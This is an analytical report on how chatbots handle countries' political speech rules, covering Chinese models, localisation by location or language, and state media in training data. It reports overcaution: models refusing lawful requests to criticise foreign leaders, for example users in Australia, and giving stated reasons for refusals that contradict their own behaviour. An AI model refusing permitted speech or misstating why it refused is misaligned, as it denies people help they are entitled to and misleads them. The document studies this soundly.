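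Other evidence suggests that GLM models are unusually open. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI asked Chinese and foreign models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively.

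By the government's standards, an answer like that could harm the nation's image. Some Chinese models therefore allow statements that the rules appear to target, while others refuse harmless ones. RSF, a press freedom organisation, tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and in *Controlling information in the age of AI* it describes Chinese models as "a state‑of‑the‑art instrument for tight control over information". That description fits DeepSeek much better than it fits GLM.

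How testers reach a model may explain some of the variation. *InfoOps Bench* sent every request in English through OpenRouter, an American service that connects users to many companies' models. Z.ai could apply stricter filters to its chatbot for the Chinese public, which is the service that Chinese officials have to approve.

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 posts, but this does not fully explain Kimi K3's results. Even if the model had written all 55, its rate would have risen only from 24% to about 52%, far below the 88% for uncontroversial claims. The rest of the gap probably comes from the model's training, or from instructions or filters that the testers could not see.

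### Regulation, training data and caution

None of these tests can show how much of a restriction comes from Chinese law, because the companies that have to follow it also train their models on more Chinese text, some of it from state media, and decide for themselves how much risk to take. All three can affect the answers a tester sees.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of training data by asking the questions in English as well. If missing or slanted Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have been far more open in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

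The comparison is useful but not decisive, because a model can still apply what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English.

The comparison with less sensitive questions makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation, because a weak model should do badly on those questions too. But it doesn't rule out gaps in the training data, which would also be largest on the most sensitive subjects, because Chinese censors have removed the most information about them. Pan and Xu's software also counted phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so some refusals could reflect a real lack of information.

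Release dates also provide some evidence that regulation increased refusals. The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But a single early model is thin evidence, and ChatGLM came from an academic group that may have had different priorities from a commercial company.

Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence that politics matters, because changing only the place names changed the answer. Gaps in general ability or a uniform avoidance of controversy could not produce that result. Their experiment cannot show whether a model refused because its developer had trained it to follow Chinese rules, because it had learned the pattern from censored text, or because training it to refuse harmful requests had made it refuse anything similar.

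The companies behind GLM and DeepSeek have the same regulator, yet their models differ by 70 points on the same claims. This suggests that the rules leave companies considerable discretion, at least in the versions they offer abroad. Regulation still matters, since a company can only be cautious about rules that exist, but a needless refusal may be the company's choice rather than a government requirement.

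Comparing one model before and after its registration would isolate the effect of the rules much better. Researchers could ask both versions identical questions and look for new refusals, deflections and official positions. Outsiders rarely have the earlier version, so the companies and the officials who approve their models are best placed to do this.

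## Whether each country's rules can reach only that country's users

Chinese models refused about a quarter of the political requests that Liu and colleagues set in foreign democracies, where Beijing's rules have no reason to apply. A company that wants to respect many countries' rules faces the same problem many times over. It has to match each restriction to the right people as well as to the right questions, so for every message it must decide:

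1. which country's rules apply
2. whether the question falls under them
3. what answer they permit
4. what to tell the user about any restriction

If a company got each of these four decisions right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would handle only about 81% of sensitive messages correctly (0.95 to the fourth power).

### A Thai student in Berlin

Suppose a Thai student in Berlin asks a study app, in Thai, about her country's monarchy. An American company made the app, which runs on another firm's model.

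She is in Germany, so German law is the obvious choice, and Germany abolished its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state in 2018. But Thailand claims authority over her too. Section 7 of its penal code, in the English text of the International Commission of Jurists' *Criminal Code*, lets Thai courts punish certain offences committed abroad, including everything in sections 107 to 129, and lèse-majesté is section 112. The provision covers "whoever" commits the offence, so a German classmate who insulted the king would also be breaking Thai law. The code bars a second punishment for some acts that a foreign court has already judged, but not for these offences.

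The student has more to fear than her classmate because she will probably go home. FIDH's *Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* (2026), a submission by human-rights groups to the United Nations, counts at least 208 people, including 14 children, whom Thai authorities charged over political expression between March 2022 and March 2026. The charges were brought under several laws, most notably the one on lèse-majesté.

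A company that followed Thai law literally would have to apply it to users everywhere. It is more workable to follow the law of the place where the user is, as social networks do when they block a post only in certain countries. But when an app uses another company's model, the model's maker may not know that a user is in Berlin. The app company can estimate her location from her internet address, but it sends her question to the model from its own server, perhaps in Virginia. Unless the app company also sends her location, the model's maker sees only the server's location.

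If Thai rules did apply, the company would next have to decide whether her question falls under them. Asking when the king took the throne clearly doesn't, but asking for a joke about his spending might. A question about why some Thais want to repeal the lèse-majesté law is harder, because an honest answer repeats criticism of the monarchy. A keyword filter would be bad at telling these questions apart. Thai is also written without spaces between words, so a simple filter can find a forbidden word inside a harmless phrase.

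The permitted answer depends on what Thai courts treat as an insult, which a model may not have learned. *Place Matters* (2025) tests how often models invent laws when they answer the same legal question for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers chose places with laws in English, and suspected that the differences would be larger for places with less widely used languages.

Finally, someone has to tell her what happened. If the app answers fully under German law, it could still warn her that posting the answer might lead to prosecution in Thailand, which would protect her without withholding anything. If the model omits something, the app company may be unable to explain why, because another firm trained the model. OpenAI's promise of notices, for example, does not bind companies that build their own apps on its models.

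### Location, language, nationality or subject

A company could choose which rules to apply in four ways, and only one of them gives the student in Berlin German rules.

| Basis for the rule | How the company learns it | People it treats wrongly | Rules for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address or phone position | People whose connection runs through another country | German |
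| Language | The message | Migrants, students abroad, and speakers of a language that several countries share | Thai |
| Nationality | The user has to say | Dual nationals, and citizens living under another country's law | Thai |
| Subject | The message | Everyone abroad who asks about that country | Thai |

Applying each country's rules according to users' location fits best with most laws, which usually apply within a territory. X uses location to block some of Grok's pictures of real people, DW reported. But users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. A government that wants to stop most people from seeing something might accept that some will do this, as it does with websites.

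Nationality would be the worst basis in practice for deciding which country's rules apply to a user. A chatbot company would have to check identity documents, and would then hold a record of, for example, which Thai citizens had asked about the king.

Language is an appealing way to guess a user's country because the company always knows it, and models already seem to use it when they have no other clue. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country, and recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers described. American models assumed Chinese rules in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts, but in only 0.4% of their answers to English ones. For the Chinese models, the figures were 62% and 8%.

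Those results came from prompts without extra instructions, and many of the answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English replies described American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese replies described Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same pattern. A Chinese-speaking nurse in Munich who asks about unemployment pay may therefore get a fluent answer about China's rules, which is useless to her.

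Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or say which country its answer covers. That works well for questions about unemployment pay. But when a country restricts political answers, a user who learns that the answer depends on her country has a reason to name a different one.

Rules based only on a request's subject need no information about the user, so they are the easiest to build into a model but the most likely to affect users in other countries. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to criticise the Thai king for a user in Australia had this effect, whatever its cause.

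### A test from 12 countries

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether chatbots already treat countries differently by giving 15 models sensitive questions and statements. They presented their paper, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. Seven of the models ran on their companies' servers, seven on the researchers' own machines, and DeepSeek V3 on both.

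The researchers used VPNs to contact the hosted models from 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, India, China, Russia and Turkey. They assembled 1,118 queries about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and miscellaneous harmful subjects such as bomb-making. Of these, 873 each belonged to only one country's set, and the rest were shared. The researchers machine-translated the queries into 13 languages, and native speakers checked the translations.

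The researchers used up to 20 queries from each country's set on each subject, ten fixed and ten drawn at random, because sending every query everywhere would have cost about ten times as much. They still received more than 700,000 replies.

Three language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. To identify deflections, the researchers used two of those models and a smaller program they had trained for the task. That program flagged 54% of replies, while the two language models flagged 16% and 17%. Two people then reviewed more than 12,000 of the classifications and found the program right in 91% of cases.

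But the study defines deflection very broadly. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden to society, one model disagreed and explained why. Lipphardt and colleagues count that reply as a deflection, although it hid and evaded nothing. The program may also have learned partly to recognise touchy subjects, because many of its training examples of deflection were replies to offensive or dangerous prompts, while the plain answers came from prompts such as remarks about sunny weather. Still, it flagged only 13% of the replies from a model without safety training, so it cannot be reacting to the subject alone. The rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring censorship.

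| Subject | Replies that refused or deflected |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous harmful requests | 70% |
| Hate speech | 53% |
| Sexuality | 42% |
| Politics | 17% |
| Religion | 13% |

The models were most restrictive about content that nearly every country condemns and least restrictive about the two subjects on which countries differ most, so most of the restrictions in this study probably have little to do with national rules. Restriction rates for religion were low on average but varied widely. DeepSeek's hosted version refused or deflected 41% of the religious queries written for China, while GPT-4o mini refused or deflected less than 2%.

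### Separating location from language

The study's summary gives deflection rates of 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu as an example of differences between locations. But these are rates for prompts in each language, averaged over all the locations, so they don't measure the effect of the user's location. The detailed results allow better comparisons.

| What the researchers compared | Refused or deflected | What else could explain the gap |
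|---|---|---|
| Russia and the average location | 33.0% and 29.8% | Different models were available |
| India, Germany and Brazil, for one model on German politics | Over 50%, about 35% and about 29% | Half of the queries came from a random draw |
| Zulu, German and Portuguese prompts | 33.8%, 27.6% and 22.4% | Translation quality |
| DeepSeek and other hosted models, on the Chinese queries | 47.2% and 20.4% | The developer, not the user's location |

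Russia's lead is weak evidence that being in Russia raises the rate. Only three of the eight hosted models worked there, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest rate of any model in the study. In Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek worked. A country's average therefore depends on which companies do business there as well as on any effect of location.

The comparison of India, Germany and Brazil comes closest to isolating location. It uses the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and question set for all three, and the researchers sent their queries in every language from every location. The random draw could still have affected the results if it gave the three countries different queries. It could explain India's lead of about 21 points over Brazil by itself only if the two countries' results on the randomly drawn half differed by about 42 points, which seems unlikely but not impossible. The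 researchers also ran each query only once, and chose this case as an example of large variation.

General caution towards traffic from some countries, or a difference in Google's systems, would explain the gap, if it is real, better than localisation would. If Google were applying Indian rules to Indian users, the increase should appear on Indian subjects. India has no evident reason to shield German politicians from its own residents.

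The effect of language is easier to isolate because the researchers sent the same queries in all 13 languages. Speakers of less-used languages get more refusals and deflections. A Zulu speaker gets more than a Portuguese speaker, whether she lives in Durban or London, and no South African law requires this. Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text. They also speculate that when a model's software splits long Zulu words into pieces, some harmless pieces may resemble forbidden terms. Poor translations, or software that misjudges Zulu replies, could also account for part of the gap.

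The country-specific question sets mostly show differences between developers. Chinese models were stricter on the Chinese set even when they ran on the researchers' own machines and could not detect a user's location, at 36% compared with 22% for other downloaded models.

DeepSeek V3 was also tested in both hosted and downloaded versions. The hosted version deflected 26.8% of queries and refused 3.5%, while the downloaded version deflected 23.2% and refused 4%. (The study's abstract reverses the direction, but the results section and the appendix agree that the hosted version deflected more.) Most of the deflection and refusal was therefore present in the downloaded model, and a company cannot confine that part to one country. The gap was much larger on the Chinese religious queries, at 41% for the hosted version and about 24% for the downloaded one.

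### Where to put a country's rule

A company can enforce a local rule through post-training, hidden instructions or filters.

| Method | Precision | Cost | Updating | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Can take account of meaning, but tends to spread to related subjects and to every product | High, especially for a separate version per country | Slow, since the company has to retrain and retest | Usually nothing, or an unreliable explanation |
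| Hidden instructions | Can name the user's country, but may affect unrelated answers | Low | Minutes | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Filters | Can follow location exactly, but often misjudge meaning | Low for word lists, higher for software that weighs context | Minutes for a word list | A clear notice, if the company adds one |

A company can try to apply each country's rules only to that country's users by putting the user's location in the chatbot's hidden instructions, but this can also change answers to unrelated questions. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) told five models which of 193 countries the user was in, then asked 100 open-ended questions that had nothing to do with place. The models almost never mentioned the country when they weren't given a location, but when the hidden instructions included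 one, the share of answers mentioning the country ranged from 4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 22% (Llama 3.1 8B).

In a related test, researchers put the user's location in a short profile before the question. Qwen3-8B answered a request for a metaphor about time with "a tide in Kiribati". When the researchers gave the location as "Unknown", Llama sometimes treated that as a place too and wrote about "Unknown locals". Extra training to stop such references barely changed Llama and made Qwen worse.

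A stray mention of Kiribati is harmless, but Col and Chan counted only explicit place names, so they would have missed subtler changes in tone or caution. When Lipphardt and colleagues told a downloaded copy of Qwen 2.5 where the user was, its rate of refusals and deflections did not change significantly. Naming a country is evidently not enough to make a model apply that country's rules, so the company would have to spell them out and check that the model follows them.

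Filters are better suited to a narrow legal ban. The company knows the user's approximate location, can switch on a filter for one country, and can have it display the same accurate notice every time. But filters handle meaning poorly. Chinese filters, for example, blocked questions about Ralph Lauren's annual report. Filters also suit bans much better than requirements to state an official position, because a filter can block an answer about Taiwan but can't write the approved one.

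Post-training is the method an app company can do least about. The Oversight Board switched off the optional filters in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services for its test, and many models still refused to criticise certain leaders. The company behind the Berlin student's app could also switch off those filters, but a model like these would still tend to refuse. The company could instruct the model to answer, but the Oversight Board warns that businesses may find restrictions in the foundation model much harder to override than to add.

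Separate services for separate countries avoid some of these problems. In early 2024, Yu compared Chinese models on Hugging Face, an international site for open models, with the versions on Chinese platforms (*Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*). Asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, Baichuan's model on Hugging Face answered that politics can interfere with the courts, while the version on the company's own website answered that the courts work independently. Qwen's answers also differed between sites, but DeepSeek's favoured the government on both.

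Yu used few questions, and some models changed their answers when she repeated them, so her results are examples rather than a measurement. Still, they suggest that a company can limit at least some restrictions to users in its home country by running two services. That is manageable for a Chinese company with one strict home market, but a company that wanted to respect 50 countries' rules this way would have to build, test and update 50 services.

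None of this helps with open-weight models, because their developers never learn where a copy is running. Any country-specific rule depends on whoever runs the copy to apply it, and that may be the person the rule is meant to restrict.

### What companies tell users

In the Oversight Board's 2026 test, Llama 4 Maverick gave users poor notices when it refused requests. Many refusals contained little more than "I can't help with that," while others mentioned sensitivity, safety or a supposed rule against criticising any leader.

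Some replies did name a country's law. DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer against the Saudi government could violate Saudi law, and Llama said that criticising leaders may be illegal in places "including China". These replies come closest in form to a good notice because they identify the country and give a reason. But the models wrote these explanations themselves, so they may not give the real reason. The user was also in Australia, where neither law applied, and a company can be wrong to restrict a user even if the notice is clear.

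Companies' published statistics do not supply the missing information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for user data other than content in the first half of 2026, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Those requests were for information about users, not demands to change what ChatGPT tells them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish regular reports on its moderation, including what it did in response to government orders. These reports are useful to regulators, but the student in Berlin could not use them to find out whether a rule had shaped her answer.

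The Oversight Board tested models through the connections that businesses use, not through consumer apps, and did not vary the user's location or language. No published test appears to have measured how often people in countries with legal restrictions see a notice in ChatGPT or its rivals. Researchers could find out by sending the same questions about Thailand's king from Bangkok and Berlin, in both Thai and English. If a company had confined Thai rules to users in Thailand, the restriction and its notice would appear only in Bangkok, in both languages.

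## Whether restrictions spread beyond the countries that impose them

A chatbot can apply a Thai law to a user in Australia without anyone deciding that it should, because its model may have learned to refuse whatever is illegal in the country a request mentions. A model can also learn a government's version of events from its training text and repeat it to people abroad. Two studies from 2026 measured these effects. The Oversight Board counted how often models refused to criticise governments, and Waight and colleagues traced state-controlled news from training data into chatbots' answers.

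### Requests to criticise ten governments

The Oversight Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 its testers sent seven requests about each place to ten models from six companies, in English and from Australia. Each request named one of four targets: the leader's office, the leader in person, a governing institution such as the Chinese Communist Party or the House of Lords, or the government as a whole. They made every request five times and collected 13,524 replies.

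Two of the requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. Both figures include some flyers and limericks that contained no criticism, which the Board counted as refusals. Software sorted the replies, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

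The odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the comparison covers only ten places.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for flyers and limericks together, for eight of the ten.

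| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models and faces the same laws with each, yet only Gemini 3 Pro refused. A difference in how Google trained the two models is a better explanation than a company-wide decision to follow foreign speech laws, which would apply to both.

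The Board calls the first model in the table "Claude Sonnet 4", but its specifications list Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this is the model that scored 94% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness between American parties. It treated Republicans and Democrats almost alike, but refused requests about restrictive countries nearly four times as often as requests about permissive ones.

### Differences between leaders

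The clearest contrasts come from the flyers that named a leader. The table shows how many of five requests three of the models refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
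| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers about Cambodia's king, Norodom Sihamoni. All three models wrote every flyer about King Charles, so a general reluctance to mock monarchs cannot explain the refusals.

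Harsh laws do not fully explain the pattern either. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote all five flyers about Erdoğan. Foreign newspapers criticise him constantly but print far less about Cambodia's king, so the models may have had plenty of examples to follow for Erdoğan.

Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwanese targets and 7.5% of those about targets in the other four permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively.

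Obedience to Beijing would not explain these refusals, because China's government regards Lai as a separatist and would welcome a flyer against him. The models may instead have learned that Taiwan is contentious and become cautious about everything connected with it. If so, a dispute between governments can make a chatbot less useful to critics on both sides.

### Opinions about governments

Three more requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The remaining two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to endorse such violence in a limerick. The models refused each of these five requests about as often for one type of country as for the other. They refused 41% of the opinion requests in both groups, and more than 90% of the requests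 about violence.

When models answered, their opinions did differ between permissive and restrictive governments. They were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, mainly because of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. They were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive one, mainly because of Llama and the two DeepSeek models. Most of these answers came from models that rarely refused, so the averages are weak evidence about models such as Claude.

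Whenever Llama gave an opinion about supporting a target in a restrictive country, it answered no, usually citing human rights. Yet for targets in all five of those countries, it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against them. Caution about the dangers of protest would explain this apparent contradiction. Across all the models, 57% of the replies that advised against protesting in restrictive countries included reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places.

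DeepSeek's models seem to favour China specifically, rather than avoid criticising any country that restricts criticism. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about Chinese targets were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Chinese targets in 84% of its opinions but the Turkish ones in only 2%, although both countries restrict criticism.

### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer about Erdoğan, it replied, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it wrote all five flyers about Trump. Every model except Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast contradicted itself in this way at least once.

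A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Refusals in its training examples usually include a reason, such as safety or company policy, so its own refusals tend to include one too. That reason may have played no part in the refusal, and the model has no record of its training to check. The reasoning some models write out before answering has the same weakness, so the 57% figure for "risk" is only a clue to why they refuse.

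A model's behaviour can disprove its stated reason for refusing more easily than it can confirm it. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté in almost all of its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian kings. Those laws would explain why it refused in these cases but was willing to criticise King Charles. But the same pattern would appear if its training data contained few criticisms of the Thai and Cambodian kings. Researchers could test this by telling the model that Thailand had repealed its law. If the refusals continued, the law was probably not the cause.

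The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause. It suggests that models pick up weak associations from training data, but that post-training more likely explains the consistent refusals. All six companies tell users not to break local laws, and post-training that reflects those terms could teach a model to avoid anything illegal in the country the user names. A company could also have restricted a subject deliberately. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

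### Whether the refusals protect users

Some refusals may come from training meant to keep users safe. A chatbot that wrote a flyer for someone in Bangkok might help put that person in prison. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation because people hand out flyers in public. Danger to the people involved also came up in several refusals.

The Australian setting weakens this defence, because Australians may lawfully protest against the Thai king. Refusing to help them with a flyer protects nobody and withholds help with lawful speech. The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Several of these models would give them less help than they would give people demonstrating against the British government, because of foreign laws that do not apply in Brisbane.

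However, the setting is better evidence of the refusals' effect than of why the models refused. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the named country, so it read like a message from someone in Thailand or Saudi Arabia. The testers also used the connections that businesses use, which normally give a model only the text and not the sender's location. Even a model trained to refuse only when a user was in danger could not have known that this user was safe.

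The results for Taiwan and Turkey are harder to explain as user protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four out of five flyers against Lai, although such a flyer puts nobody in Taiwan at risk of prison. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote all the flyers against Erdoğan, which could put someone in Turkey at risk.

The limerick results also count slightly against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 59% of requests for critical material about restrictive countries. Half of those requests were for limericks and half for flyers, so even if it refused every flyer, it must have refused at least 18% of the limericks. For permissive places, it refused 16% of the two combined and a smaller share of limericks than flyers, so it refused less than 16% of the limericks. It was therefore at least somewhat less willing to satirise restrictive governments, even though the limerick request mentioned neither a protest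 nor the user's location.

A refusal would also be a crude way to protect someone, because a newcomer to Thailand would not learn from it that the flyer could lead to prison. With a warning, the newcomer would learn of the risk, and a Thai dissident who understood it could still choose to go ahead. A chatbot could also ask where the protest was.

Researchers could test how much of the pattern comes from concern for users by repeating the request for a protest outside the Thai consulate in Brisbane. If a model that had refused the original flyer wrote this one, danger to the user would be a plausible reason for the first refusal. If it still refused, the reason would be that the flyer was about the king.

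### Limits of the test and newer models

The requests differed only in the place and the target, so those names must have caused the difference in refusals. But the test cannot show that the places' speech laws were the reason, because the restrictive countries also differ from the permissive ones in how dangerous protest is and how much English text criticises their leaders. The results may not hold for consumer apps or other languages, which the Board did not test.

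The Board's money comes from a trust that Meta funded. According to the Board's report, Meta had no role in the research, and the results were unfavorable to the company, whose Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps between the two groups of countries.

No one appears to have repeated the Board's requests on newer models, and related tests have had mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still refused political requests more often when they concerned China. However, *InfoOps Bench* found that Claude Opus 5 wrote posts critical of China more often than posts on uncontroversial subjects. These tests used different requests, so they do not show whether newer Claude models would write the flyer about Xi.

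### State media in the training data

Users can at least see a refusal. When state media influences an answer, they usually have no sign that anything is missing or slanted.

Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They call this material state-coordinated news, and they looked for its influence in six studies.

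| What the researchers did | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a public training dataset for the state's text | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched | Description |
| Asked commercial models to complete distinctive state phrases | Models completed 3% to almost 10% | Indirect sign that the models had seen the text |
| Gave Llama 2 extra training on state-scripted articles | More favourable answers almost 80% of the time after 6,400 articles | Causal for this model |
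| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answer more favourable 69% to 88% of the time | Causal for the language, not for state media |
| Repeated this with questions from real users | Chinese answers again more favourable | Causal for the language, not for state media |
| Compared 37 countries' languages with English | Less press freedom went with more favourable answers | Correlation |

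The state's share of political text was much higher than 1.64%. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the average. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The others were full or partial copies on other sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

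There were 41 times as many documents matching the state's text as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this ratio counts copies of the state's text anywhere on the web and only those Wikipedia pages that came from its own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. By the researchers' measure, the state's phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the repetitiveness of official language does not explain the result. The phrases were very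 probably in the models' training data.

### The retraining experiment

The Llama 2 experiment is the only one of the six in which the researchers controlled the training data. They chose a model trained on very little Chinese text and trained each copy further on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Then they gave every copy the same English training in answering questions.

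All three collections made the answers more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training a model on 64,000 documents from each collection, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages both said it was. The model trained on scripted news replied that China was "a democratic country".

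Scripted news in the mainland's simplified Chinese also made answers more favourable in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, in Japanese and, to a smaller degree, in Korean. These writing systems share some characters with simplified Chinese, which a model processes as the same units. Beijing's press could therefore influence the answers that a reader in Taipei or Tokyo gets.

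The experiment shows that state news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's or Claude's, because commercial models are trained differently. The state's articles were the last large body of text that the experiment's model was trained on, and recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. A commercial model is trained on such articles mixed in with trillions of other words, and then goes through much more post-training.

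### Chinese questions and English questions

If state media does influence commercial models, their answers in Chinese should favour China's government more than their answers in English. To check, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine people judging them could not tell which language each question had been asked in. The judges found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 53%, about what guessing would produce.

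When software judged the answers, other models showed the same pattern, with figures from 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Some models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. China's state media generally covers both governments favourably, so its influence would have this effect.

These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model could reach 88% with small differences in tone. In one fairly mild example from the research, ChatGPT was asked whether China was a democracy. It answered in English that China was not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depended on the definition of democracy, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

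The difference also appeared when the researchers used questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In half of a sample of political conversations with ChatGPT in Chinese, users asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. A slanted answer can therefore end up in text that other people read, with nothing to show where the slant came from.

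This effect depends on the language of the question, not on where the user is. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver or Kuala Lumpur who asks in Chinese may get an answer influenced by the mainland's press, and someone in Shanghai who asks in English may get a more critical one.

### The comparison of 37 countries

China might be a special case, so Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. This threshold excluded shared languages such as Arabic and Spanish, in which no single government controls most of the press. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, both in its official language and in English.

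The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. Where the press was freest, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. When journalists are free to criticise their government, models also learn from that criticism.

Press freedom is correlated with wealth and the amount of text available in a language, among other things. A model trained on little Turkmen text might give bland, positive answers about everything when asked in Turkmen. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern did not appear, so it seems specific to what people write about their own governments.

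### Other explanations for the language gap

People may write favourably about their government because they support it or are afraid to criticise it, not because they are repeating its press. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news. But censorship has shaped ordinary web pages too, and the six studies cannot separate the effect of text the government has added from the effect of criticism it has removed.

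Post-training is another possible cause. Companies do much of it in English, so a model may apply what it has learned about balance less reliably in other languages. This would widen the gap even if the training data contained nothing from the state.

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media when they answer. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* tested how models discuss Iran in Persian and found that their answers became nearly the same when they all used the same search results. Another AI model scored the answers, and no person checked the scores. If the finding is right, two chatbots with the same training data can still differ because they search differently, and removing state media from the training data would not be enough to keep it out of their answers.

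Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media is the best explanation for all six. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they traced the same material from web pages to models and showed in an experiment that it can change the models' answers. For the 37 other governments they have only the final correlation, so it is much less certain that each government's press has shaped the answers in its language.

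### What newer models do

The models in the original paper are now old, so Waight and colleagues repeated parts of the research on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page compares answers to Chinese and English questions from nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the link with press freedom also held for GPT-5.5.

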